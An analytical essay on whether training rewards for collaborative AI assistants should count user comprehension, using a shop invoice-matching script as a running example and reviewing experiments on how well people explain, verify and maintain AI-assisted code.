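# Should an AI conversation count as a success if the user does not understand the result?

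## How a collaborative conversation is scored today

A multi-turn assistant is a language model that works on a task with a person over a series of messages. It asks questions, writes drafts and revises them as the person responds. The conversation usually produces an artifact, such as a program, document, spreadsheet or analysis. Most attempts to score these conversations start from the artifact because it is the one thing left to inspect when the conversation ends.

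The score matters because developers train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model holds many conversations, each conversation gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more frequent. A score given once, at the end of the conversation, is a terminal reward. It usually depends mainly on checks, which are the automatic tests or graders that decide whether the artifact is acceptable. Real people are too slow and expensive for this many conversations, so a second language model plays the person. This simulated user has a description of what the person wants, reveals it gradually, and ends the conversation when the artifact seems to fit.

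This scoring does not measure whether the user understands the result. Someone can leave with a program that passes every check and be unable to explain it, find a fault in it or change it later. Reasonable people disagree about whether that conversation succeeded, but a reward based only on the artifact counts it as a success by default, and training an assistant on that reward will reinforce conversations like it.

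### CollabLLM, step by step

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, set out to cure a particular fault in assistants. Developers usually reward a model for each reply separately, and a model that learns this way tends to answer at once, guessing at whatever the user left out. A clarifying question looks poor by that standard, since it delivers nothing yet. The remedy in CollabLLM is to score the whole conversation and then work out how much each reply contributed. The conversation score is

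conversation score = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the artifact with a reference. An extraction step first pulls the final version out of the conversation, so the score does not measure the exchange that led to it. For code, the score is the final program's pass rate on its tests. For mathematics, it is whether the final answer is right, and for documents, it is BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with that of a target text.

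Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The formula penalizes token use as a proxy for the time a user spends reading and typing, and λ is the penalty per token. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, and capped the total penalty at 1. They used a lower value for documents because document length varies so much that a higher value would often reach the cap. For code, the penalty reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens, and further text doesn't increase it.

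Another language model scores interactivity. It gives the assistant a grade of 1, 2 or 3 for engagement, clarity and grasp of what the user needs, and the training code converts the grade to a number between 0 and 1. The top grade is for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions and "significantly enhances understanding and problem-solving". This criterion is the part of the reward most closely related to the user's understanding, but the judge reads only a transcript and can't check what the user understood.

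The formula scores a whole conversation, but training requires a score for each reply. When the assistant has several candidate replies partway through a conversation, the procedure simulates what would follow each one. The simulated user responds, the assistant continues, and the exchange runs for up to two further turns. The procedure runs this simulation three times per candidate, scores each resulting conversation with the formula and averages the scores. That average is the candidate's "multiturn-aware reward", and training favours the candidates with higher averages.

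One coding case in the paper shows the benefit of looking ahead. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes it at once and adds steps nobody requested, such as converting everything to lower case and dropping common words. The CollabLLM model first asks about such choices. At that point both replies get a task score of zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code, and a judge rating helpfulness alone prefers the code. When the score includes the simulated turns that follow, the question scores clearly higher because it leads to a program that passes every test.

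The method improved what it was designed to improve. One version, trained from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, had a pass rate of 13.0% on coding tasks, compared with 11.0% for the same model prompted to be proactive. Its interactivity score rose from 0.34 to 0.52, and its conversations became shorter. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Participants rated the document and the interaction on scales from 1 to 10. The trial did not test what they could explain or revise afterwards.

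Anyone can now train a model on this reward with verl, an open-source training library. verl's *Recipe* (2025) for running CollabLLM gives the reward three weights: 1 for accuracy, 1 for interactivity and −0.0001 for the number of tokens. Its example uses a mathematics dataset, so the penalty per token is a fifth of the one in the paper. The recipe lists no cap on the penalty, though the metric's code may apply one.

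### A script that accepts nearly the right amount

Suppose a shop manager asks an assistant for a script that matches bank payments to invoices. The assistant writes one, and it passes all its tests. But the script also accepts any payment within 1% of the invoice, which the manager did not ask for, so a payment of 1,985 settles a bill for 2,000. The tests include only exact payments and payments that are far off, so they don't reveal this rule. A programmer might well defend it, since bank charges and rounding take small sums off transfers. The manager might defend it too, or might be losing money to a customer who has noticed the rule and underpays by 15 each time.

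The assistant gives the manager the same script in conversations A and B. The manager learns of the 1% rule only in B, where the assistant writes 600 more tokens, about a page of text, explaining how the script decides that an invoice is paid.

Suppose A runs to 1,200 tokens and B to 1,800, and both get the middle grade for interactivity, which is worth 0.5 if the three grades are evenly spaced. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, A scores 1 − 0.12 + 0.5 = 1.38 and B scores 1 − 0.18 + 0.5 = 1.32. B scores 0.06 lower because it tells the manager something true about the manager's own books. The published recipe uses this penalty, and so does the paper for documents. Under the paper's penalty for code, which is the relevant one for a script, B loses 0.30. The total penalty is capped, which reduces the loss in long conversations. If A had already used 2,000 tokens, the explanation would add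 no penalty.

The interactivity judge's grade could reverse the result. One grade is worth 0.5, more than either penalty. At the lower penalty, B breaks even if the explanation raises the chance of the next higher grade by 12 percentage points, which is plausible. At the penalty for code, the increase would have to be 60 points, which is hard to believe. The judge would also grade a lively exchange about column headings just as highly, so an assistant could get the better grade without mentioning the 1% rule.

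In the text-splitting case, talking to the user helped because it changed the code. Here the code is the same either way, so two simulated turns after the handover, the manager is as content in A as in B. The month when the accounts don't balance comes long after those turns. A better test, such as one with a payment of 1,985, would have exposed the rule if it is a mistake. But if the rule is acceptable, the code will pass better tests too, and the manager will still need to know about the rule to run the shop's accounts.

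### What newer work adds

More recent research keeps the same structure. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, published in October, train an assistant to predict how the user will answer before it sends anything. The assistant writes a draft and then the reply it expects. A classifier labels that predicted reply satisfied or unsatisfied, and the assistant revises in private until the label is "satisfied" or it runs out of revisions. It can also skip the drafting and ask a question. The reward, which the training computes once per conversation, is

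reward = task score − 0.01 × user effort

where effort is a weighted average of the number of turns, the length of the user's messages and the length of the assistant's visible ones, each as a share of a maximum. Accuracy on a mathematics task rose from 74.1% to 79.6% compared with a plainer use of the same training algorithm. With the reward unchanged, learning to predict replies also cut the number of messages the simulated user had to send, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

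Even an assistant that models its user this closely can miss what the user hasn't understood, because it learns to predict the user's next message. The manager in A, who doesn't know about the 1% rule, would reply that the script looks fine. The classifier would mark that reply as satisfied, and the draft would go out.

Effort can strongly affect training despite its weight of only 0.01. It cannot exceed 1, so B can lose at most 0.01 in raw reward, but the training algorithm rescales the rewards. It samples a group of conversations on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If some scripts pass their tests and others fail, that difference far outweighs effort. If every script passes, only effort separates the conversations, and the division magnifies even a small gap. In a group that held only A and B, A would receive about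 +1 and B about −1, almost regardless of the size of the gap. This follows from the arithmetic and nobody has measured it here, but it suggests that the pressure against explaining is strongest where the artifacts are already good.

When Zeng and colleagues encouraged an assistant to ask more clarifying questions, its task score fell in mathematics, coding and writing. This is a reason not to reward an assistant simply for talking more.

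People who find task success too narrow a measure have mostly wanted to count the cost of the conversation as well. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) defines a session's productivity as its quality minus its cost, both in standard deviations from the average for that task. Cost is the user's tokens plus half the assistant's. The case for including it is strong. Travel-planning sessions with the same top quality rating ranged in cost from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70, yet a measure of task success treats them all as equal. On this index, B is less productive than A because it has the same quality and a cost 300 higher.

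Imai and colleagues do not conclude from this that shorter sessions are better. Sessions with higher costs tended to be better when people were writing up related research (a correlation of 0.55) and worse when they were making charts (−0.48). In the most productive quarter of sessions, the assistant spent 44% of its turns asking questions to clarify or redirect, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. Users' own ratings were not a consistent guide. With quality held equal, satisfaction fell as cost rose in one dataset, while in the charts study people were more confident after sessions with higher costs.

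The paper says that where learning is the aim, quality should mean retention, transfer or independent problem solving. Understanding would count under that definition, but the paper's example is a student, whereas the shop manager wants the invoices matched and isn't trying to learn. In the paper's own experiments, quality always means the quality of the artifact. The paper also acknowledges that token counts leave out the effort of working out whether an answer is correct. In conversation A, the manager has 600 fewer tokens to read but an unknown amount of checking to do later.

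Evaluation follows much the same pattern as training. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 coding tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A simulated user repeats the original developer's requests when they become relevant. The benchmark scores the final code against a weighted list of goals and separately reports how much correction the agent needed. A and B would tie on the code, but B might score worse on corrections, because a manager who hears of the 1% rule can object to it.

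None of these scores would change if the user's knowledge changed and nothing else did. A comprehension term would fix this by making part of the reward depend on whether the user can explain, verify and maintain the artifact. The formulas could include one. verl lets its users add a metric with a line of configuration, and CollabLLM notes that other aspects of a conversation, such as clarity, could be added to the score. But nobody seems to have supplied the measurement. As of October 2026, no published system appears to train a collaborative assistant on what its users understand, whether measured or predicted. This is hard to prove, and a laboratory could be doing it privately. The claim also excludes tutoring systems, where learning is the whole purpose. Understanding would be awkward to measure in the simulated users in these experiments, because they start with reference material that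 a real user would not have.

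## What it means to understand an artifact

Rewarding understanding requires first defining it. A person who has to keep using an artifact understands it if they can explain, verify, and maintain it. Explaining means telling someone else what the artifact does and why it does it that way. Verifying means determining whether it is right, including in cases that the checks miss. Maintaining means changing it without breaking it. People often have one of these abilities but lack the others.

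### Three people and one script

The manager in conversation B, who read the extra page, can explain the invoice script, including the 1% rule and the reason for it. But suppose a customer with two open invoices, for 1,990 and 2,000, pays 1,990. The payment is within 1% of both, so the script might close the wrong one. A manager who knows only the explanation may never think of this case, and couldn't fix the script anyway.

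The shop's bookkeeper can verify the script's results. She compares its list of paid invoices with the bank statement, knows which customers pay from abroad and which one tends to pay short, and notices when the script closes a bill that should have stayed open. She can't explain why it made that mistake, and she has never opened the file.

A friend who programs can maintain the script. When the shop changes banks, he adapts the script to the new bank's file format in an evening and leaves everything else working. But he doesn't know whether the 1% tolerance is right for this shop, which limits what he can safely change. If he removes the tolerance, the existing tests will still pass because they don't include a payment that is slightly off, but every transfer that lost a few units to bank charges will show up as unpaid.

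In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, Mahmoud (2026) makes nearly the same division, asking students to explain, verify, modify and account for what they build with AI. Accounting means disclosing the AI's part and accepting responsibility for the result, which is a duty rather than a kind of understanding. Two of Mahmoud's conditions are worth adopting. An explanation has to be specific enough to support predictions, so the manager should be able to say that the script will reject 1,975. Verification has to be independent, so asking the assistant whether its own script is correct doesn't count.

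### Understanding for a particular use

Wyrich (2023) complains in *Source Code Comprehension* that researchers spent decades running experiments on how programmers understand code without defining what they were measuring. Wyrich defines it as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". The degree of accomplishment depends on how well the person's mental model of how the code works matches reality for that person's goals. Someone looking for one bug will form a different model from someone learning the whole program, and a complete model isn't always worth the effort.

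Whether a user understands a script depends on how they will use it, so the same knowledge can count as understanding in one case and not in another. A manager who will run the script once, to clear last year's backlog, and then go through the results with the bookkeeper needs to know little more than how to read the list. If the script will run every night and send reminders to customers, the same manager needs to know about the 1% rule and the problem with two similar invoices.

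People who know what they want to do with a program can still misjudge which parts of it matter for that purpose. Wyrich recounts a study from the 1980s in which some programmers traced how data moved through a whole program before modifying it, while others read only the parts that seemed relevant. The first group modified the program more successfully. They had learned how the parts interacted as well as what each one did. So a sensible standard for understanding would cover the tasks the user is likely to face, including some the user hasn't thought of.

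Wyrich also distinguishes what code does, what it should do and what its author intended. Verifying a script means comparing the first two, so the bookkeeper can do it without knowing anyone's intentions. Explaining a script usually requires knowing the intention too, which can be difficult when an AI wrote it. Nobody at the shop asked for the 1% rule, so there may be no decision behind it for the manager to report. Explaining why the rule is there therefore has to mean justifying it for this shop, whatever led the assistant to write it.

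### Naur's view that the program is in people's heads

The idea that a program depends on its makers' understanding is much older than AI assistants. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

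Naur's programmers can say which part of the real world each piece of the program corresponds to and justify why each piece is as it is. They can also respond sensibly to a request for change, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. The first two abilities amount to explaining, and the third to maintaining. Naur doesn't list verifying, probably because people who had built a program for a job they knew could be expected to recognise a wrong result. A user who receives finished code can't be expected to do the same.

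Naur's main evidence is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The group that built it gave a second group the full documentation, the annotated code and personal advice on extending it. In several major cases the second group still proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original group spotted the problems at once and offered simple solutions. Later programmers worked on the compiler without the original group's advice, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure useless.

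Naur calls a program dead when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. By that standard, the invoice script in conversation A was never alive. Naur also claims that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, which seems too strong. He bases this on a few large systems, and a competent programmer can work out a short script by reading it. The milder claim, that rebuilding a theory takes a lot of work and may produce a different one, is easier to accept.

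A newer objection is that nobody needs to understand code they can replace. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. They describe an emerging practice called "regenerative software", in which a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure and has the code rebuilt on demand. Naur gave similar advice about dead programs, which was to discard the text and let a new team solve the problem afresh. But Naur's new team would form a theory as they worked, whereas no person does when an agent rebuilds the script. The manager would still have to decide what counts as a paid invoice. If the specification leaves that open, each new version of the script may define it differently.

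### What comprehension is not

Wyrich imagines a visitor to the Museum of Modern Art who looks at a framed page of code for half a minute, says he understands it and walks on. His felt understanding, or how well he says he understands the code, can differ a good deal from what he could do with it if tested. Comprehension also differs from readability, which is a property of the text. Clear names and helpful comments make a script easier to understand, but they don't improve the understanding of a manager who never opens it.

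Skill is also different from comprehension. An expert programmer who has never seen the invoice script does not understand it, and the manager could learn exactly how it treats a short payment without getting better at programming.

Understanding a text is different from remembering it or feeling that it is yours, but a well-known experiment that measured memory and ownership makes the three easy to confuse. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of its results. Even if Kosmyna and colleagues read their results correctly, poor recall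 doesn't establish poor comprehension. A writer can forget every sentence of an essay and still defend its argument, or recite it without seeing that the argument fails. People can also feel that a text is theirs without being able to defend it.

### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt", a metaphor Cunningham introduced in 1992, for the later cost of shipping code before it is ready. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) credits Jason Gorman with the term "comprehension debt" and defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and modify it. Technical debt can be found by inspecting the code, but comprehension debt is in people and can grow while the code is good and every test passes. Ahmad read 621 diary entries by 207 students on software projects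 and found that some had accepted generated code without trouble, then got stuck weeks later when they had to change it.

Later authors disagree about whether the gap belongs to a person or a team. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, look at one person working on one task. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. Her example is a student team that built its product quickly but came to a halt in week eight, when simple changes broke things in unexpected places and nobody could explain how the parts were meant to fit together. The students also hadn't written down any of the reasons for their decisions, which Storey calls intent debt. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, cover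 both cases. They define the debt as the gap between the understanding available to "an individual or team" and the understanding that present or future work requires.

Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" differently, for the reduced mental engagement they reported in people who wrote with AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) extends this idea to a general decline in skill. It describes a cycle in which students delegate their thinking, become less able to work alone and so delegate more. The paper presents this cycle as a possibility raised by its findings, and a survey of students' habits could hardly prove it.

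The shop example shows how much these meanings differ. If the manager in A spends ten minutes reading the missing page of explanation, the manager's own gap shrinks, but nobody's general skill changes. If the shop hires someone who knows the script well, the team's gap closes, but the manager's remains. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of the problem, sensibly treats unaided ability and debt as separate quantities. It counts AI-assisted output as debt if the person couldn't independently "reproduce, verify, or correct" it. Requiring people to be able to reproduce an artifact would be too strict, though, because the bookkeeper can catch the script's mistakes but could never have written it.

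For scoring a conversation, the most useful definition of comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand of an artifact and what they need to understand to work on it. A single conversation can reduce that gap but can do very little about a decline in skill over several years. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, instead measures the debt as the difference between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands, so every unread line adds to it, even one that nobody will ever have to touch. A definition based on need leaves such lines out, but someone has to estimate the need, and Mahmoud concedes that comprehension debt is not yet a validated measure.

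### Hard cases

Suppose the bookkeeper can check every line of the script's output but can't read its code. If her job is to approve the list each month, she understands enough, although checking it means doing most of the matching by hand, so the script saves her little work. If the script runs at night and sends reminders before anyone looks, she will check the output too late to stop a mistaken one, and she can't tell from past outputs how the script will handle a new kind of payment. She could maintain it, in a sense, by asking an assistant for a change and inspecting the results, but she would need to have an assistant available and know what the change should leave alone.

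An author who has forgotten the code but can rework it with the file open is better off. Oertel and colleagues count forgetting as one of the ways people come to experience cognitive debt, while Mahmoud distinguishes comprehension debt from ordinary forgetting. The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify what the author needs to do with the code. Needing twenty minutes to reread the file is not a problem for an author with an afternoon to spare, but it matters if the script fails an hour before the shop has to close its accounts. Naur's best fault-finders worked with the annotated code in front of them, so a test of understanding that forbids looking at the artifact would usually measure the wrong thing.

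Sometimes the user doesn't understand an artifact but a colleague does. Tavantzis and colleagues don't consider one person's ignorance a problem if the team can get the knowledge when it needs it, and Ahmad likewise distinguishes uneven knowledge from insufficient knowledge. On this view, a manager who can always ask the programming friend has no cognitive debt. But Storey lists dependence on one or two people as a symptom of cognitive debt, with good reason, since the friend may move away. The shop seems to have enough understanding today but could easily lose it. An assistant that sees only the manager can't tell whether there is such a friend.

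A user who is confident in a wrong explanation may be in the worst position. Suppose the manager believes that the script looks up the bank's charge on each transfer and adds it back. The manager will then predict the right result whenever a bank has taken 15 from a payment of 2,000, but the wrong one when a customer simply pays 15 too little. Because the manager sees no reason to check, they may lose money for longer than someone who admitted to not knowing. A less important error, such as being wrong about the order in which the script reads the invoices, may never change what the manager does. An error should count against comprehension only if it would lead the user to a wrong decision in the use at hand.

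### An essay and a contract

Wyrich wrote the definition for source code, but the three abilities also apply to documents with some adjustment. Suppose a student uses an assistant to write an essay arguing that high rents emptied a town's shopping street. Explaining the essay means stating its argument and saying why the evidence on rents supports it. Verifying it means checking that the figures are real and that the conclusion follows. Comparing the essay with a reference text could easily miss problems with either. Maintaining it means being able to revise the claim when a tutor points out that rents fell in the last two years, and knowing which later paragraphs depend on that claim. If the student faces an oral examination, they must be able to do all of this without the essay in front of them. A shopkeeper who wants the same text for a leaflet mainly needs the facts to be right.

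A contract is harder to verify because no one can run it to see what happens. Suppose the shop signs a supply agreement that renews for a year unless the manager gives notice 90 days before it ends, and another clause lets the supplier raise prices at renewal. The manager might explain each clause correctly and still not notice that the deadline for leaving comes before the supplier has to announce the new price. A lawyer would probably catch this, so with contracts it is often normal to rely on a colleague who understands. The manager still needs to know enough to ask before signing, because changing the contract afterward, unlike rebuilding bad code, requires the supplier's agreement.

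## What experiments find when users are tested on work an AI helped them make

Until recently, few researchers tested whether people understood code they had just written. They usually gave programmers someone else's code. Oertel and colleagues went through a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested participants on their own programs, although some teachers had questioned students about theirs. AI assistants have made this worth testing, and several teams have now done so, between them covering how well people explain, verify and maintain their code.

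### Questions about one's own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. The students didn't know they would be asked questions afterwards. Half of them used an agent that edited their files directly, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject each one. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. No students worked without AI, so the experiment only compares two ways of using it.

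The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to their own code. They could not look at the code, apart from the snippets in the questions. The average scores were:

| Kind of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
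| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group, but the individual rows are more informative. The widest gap is in the second row, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, recognising your own snippet beside an equivalent one is different from explaining, verifying or maintaining it. The shop manager could fully understand the 1% rule without knowing which of two equivalent lines carries it out. The task in the third row is much closer to explaining, so its 23-point gap is better evidence of a difference in understanding.

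The groups tied on the fourth kind of question, in which users had to make a prediction. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves, even if they don't learn how the code works. The second explanation seems more likely because both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. If so, users who only need to know how the product behaves may lose less than the average suggests.

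The gap in comprehension remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how much of the game each student had finished. They needed this adjustment because the chatbot group's games were less complete, which might have made the questions about them easier. A statistical model using only the student's background knowledge and tool explained 40% of the variation in comprehension scores, and adding the accuracy of the game raised this to 42%. Task scores would therefore have been almost no help in identifying which of these students understood their work. In the agent group, for example, beginners submitted code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood it less well.

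A second experiment found a smaller loss. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland: 34 undergraduates, 13 master's students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Everyone did two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one with none, and had up to 75 minutes for each. One task was to write new code and the other was to change an existing program. Testing the same people with and without AI reduces the risk that differences in programming skill explain the result.

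After each task, participants answered questions about the code they had written, such as where it performed a certain step or why they had chosen an approach, and could look at the code while answering. Median completeness was 35 out of 100 without AI and 84 with it. The median share of correct answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it, a difference of only about one wrong answer, since participants answered seven or eight valid questions on average.

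Martin-Lopez and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for differences between people, between tasks and in code length. Using AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58 (the odds ratio). Someone who would otherwise answer 90% of questions correctly would answer about 84% correctly with AI. The average loss was about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 11. Without the students, the odds ratio was nearly the same, at 0.55, but the interval ran from 0.17 to 1.79. The data for professionals and researchers alone are therefore compatible with a large loss, no loss or a gain.

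The loss was 6 points here, compared with about 17 among the students who built the game. Access to the code may explain much of the difference, since people don't need to remember what they can look up, although the tools, tasks and participants also differed. Most users will have the work in front of them when they need to understand it, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

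The loss was far larger on one task, in which master's students wrote tests for a program that manages films. Median completeness was 100 for students who used AI and 42.5 for those who didn't, but the AI users answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for the others. Martin-Lopez and colleagues conclude that the loss is greatest where AI helps most.

This may be right, but only 12 students did that task, some with AI and some without, and other averages in the paper weaken the case. Across their two tasks, the master's students averaged 62% with AI and 75% without it. These averages are consistent with the scores on that task only if the students with AI did roughly as well as those without it, or better, on the other task. Since the students swapped conditions between tasks, those who wrote the tests with AI may just have been worse at answering such questions.

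### What people remember two days later

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loss grows with time. The researchers gave students, mostly beginners, three short C programming exercises and analysed results from 55 of them. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the other group 69%. The students then answered ten open questions about the exercises without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

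The ChatGPT group scored 41% at the end of the session and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the other group. The gap barely changed after the session, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less during it rather than forgotten faster afterward. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with 1 of the 26 others.

Being unable to quote a line from memory matters little if the file is at hand. But other questions covered special cases that the program had to handle, and a person maintaining it might not think to look those up. The group without ChatGPT also spent longer on the exercises, about 24 minutes compared with 16. Bergh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of more time from that of deeper engagement. If time is the cause, an assistant might help by getting users to spend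 longer reading the result, but if engagement is the cause, users may have to do more of the work themselves.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues tested verification with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant was given three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task alone, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Which task they did under which condition varied from person to person. Both of a participant's solutions had to pass the researchers' tests.

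The researchers then planted small errors called mutations in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. They put four in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the mutations in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had made with the assistant and 66.9% in the unseen code.

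This is the clearest evidence that passing tests does not show how well a user understands the code, because a reward for passing tests would have scored the two programs equally. The difference in understanding was fairly small, however. Oertel and colleagues combined speed and success into a single measure, the number of seconds a person needed per mutation found. Their model gives 32.5 seconds for self-written code, 41.6 for AI-assisted code and 87.2 for unseen code. The difference between the first two only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). Prompting the assistant and reading and correcting its work seems to have given people much of the understanding they would have gained by writing the code themselves.

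A weak assistant may have contributed to that result. The team used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Given only the task description in trials before the experiment, it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts. Participants who had to repair its code probably learned from doing so. A stronger model's code would need less repair, which could leave users knowing less. But Oertel and colleagues point out that such code might also be closer to what people expect, and so easier to understand.

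Participants said they recognised 59% of the mutations they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Remembering the original wouldn't help with a fault that was there from the start, like a 1% tolerance that the shop doesn't want, so having written the code may be less of an advantage for finding such faults than for finding planted ones.

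### Thirty seconds against ten minutes

Participants in this experiment took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant. Searching for errors took 2 minutes 3 seconds in the self-written program and 2 minutes 33 seconds in the AI-assisted one. At that rate, a person would have to search the AI-assisted program about 20 times before the extra 30 seconds per search used up the ten minutes saved in writing it, which makes the time saved seem worth the loss of understanding.

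But each task required only one method, a small unit of code. Even people who had never seen the code finished in 4 minutes 8 seconds, about two minutes longer than they spent on their own code. Knowing nothing about the program could therefore add only about two minutes to each search, far less than the assistant saved. The delay could be much longer with a program that takes days to learn. By week eight, Storey's student team could no longer make simple changes, a problem that no experiment lasting an afternoon would reveal.

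The comparison also leaves out the errors people missed. On average, participants missed about 0.5 of the four mutations in their own code and 0.8 in the AI-assisted code. Whether that difference is worth ten minutes depends on what the missed error does. An error in a script that sends reminders to customers could take much longer than ten minutes to fix, while one in a script that someone runs once and checks by hand might not matter.

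### Changing the code without the agent

After the questions, Balepur and colleagues gave their students an extension task, in which the user makes a follow-up change to the artifact with little AI help. The students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colour the two players' symbols and add a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so those who had relied on the agent now had to write code themselves. Only 16% of the students said they had expected such a task.

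The two groups did about equally well. In the paper's simplified model, the agent group scored 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues argue that understanding did affect maintenance, but that another effect cancelled it out. The agent group started the extension with more complete games, which raised their scores by about 18 points, but they understood those games less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. When the model is adjusted for the accuracy of students' first versions, the agent group scores lower than the other group.

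The 20-point loss is less certain than the overall tie because Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tools but not how well students understood their code. Students who understood their code better may already have been better at changing code, and a 12-question background quiz can only partly adjust for that. Real users get both the gain and the loss, so the tie is the outcome that matters for them. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, an assistant that delivered the same code and left its users understanding it could keep the gain without the loss.

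If the agent's code were simply harder to work with, other programmers should struggle with it too. *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, tested something close to this by having developers maintain code that other people had written with or without AI. According to Martin-Lopez and colleagues, the experiment found no consistent sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. This fits the idea that comprehension debt is in people rather than in the code, since a newcomer starts without any understanding of the program, however its author wrote it. Better checks on code quality might therefore not reveal the problem.

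### Habits and code that go with better understanding

Comprehension varied considerably within the agent group. Most of its prompts (79%) were copies of the task's requirements, and students who sent them averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Those who translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element that should display a message, averaged 74%. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%, while those who sent another prompt without reviewing the last change averaged 62%. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average for the chatbot group, which had written most of its own code.

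The careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, averaging 71% on the background quiz, compared with 60% for the students who skipped the review. Only 27 students used the agent, and the same student could appear in several of these categories, so Balepur and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory.

One result suggests that explanations may not solve the problem. Balepur and colleagues say that students who copied the requirements understood least, but in their own figures the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had a slightly lower average, 64%. Those six had also done slightly better on the background quiz than the students who used other kinds of prompt. They may have asked because they were already lost, and six students are too few to establish much. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the extra page in conversation B would be enough for the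 shop manager to understand the script.

Agent users also understood their work better when the file containing the game's logic had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments. Yet several students said that comments had made the extension task easier. One said that comments had shown where to add new features, but that the code was still hard to understand as a whole because they had not reviewed it properly. Comments may therefore help people locate parts of a program without helping them understand how it works.

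Oertel and colleagues found a similar pattern with their chat assistant. People took longer to find each mutation when more of the final program came directly from the assistant, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how people tested generated code and how they tested other code. Ten participants, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

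Oertel and colleagues summarise three other experiments that also suggest it matters how people use AI. In one, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had left the coding to it. The quiz measured skill, as it tested what they had learned about the library rather than whether they understood a particular artifact.

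Qiao and colleagues (2026) had 15 people work on an existing program and found that an AI assistant improved their performance but not their comprehension, although people who repeatedly checked their work understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI among 21 people, but those who let the AI direct the work struggled to answer comprehension questions and to apply what they had learned to new tasks. These results don't contradict the larger experiments, because studies this small could easily fail to detect an average loss of 6 points.

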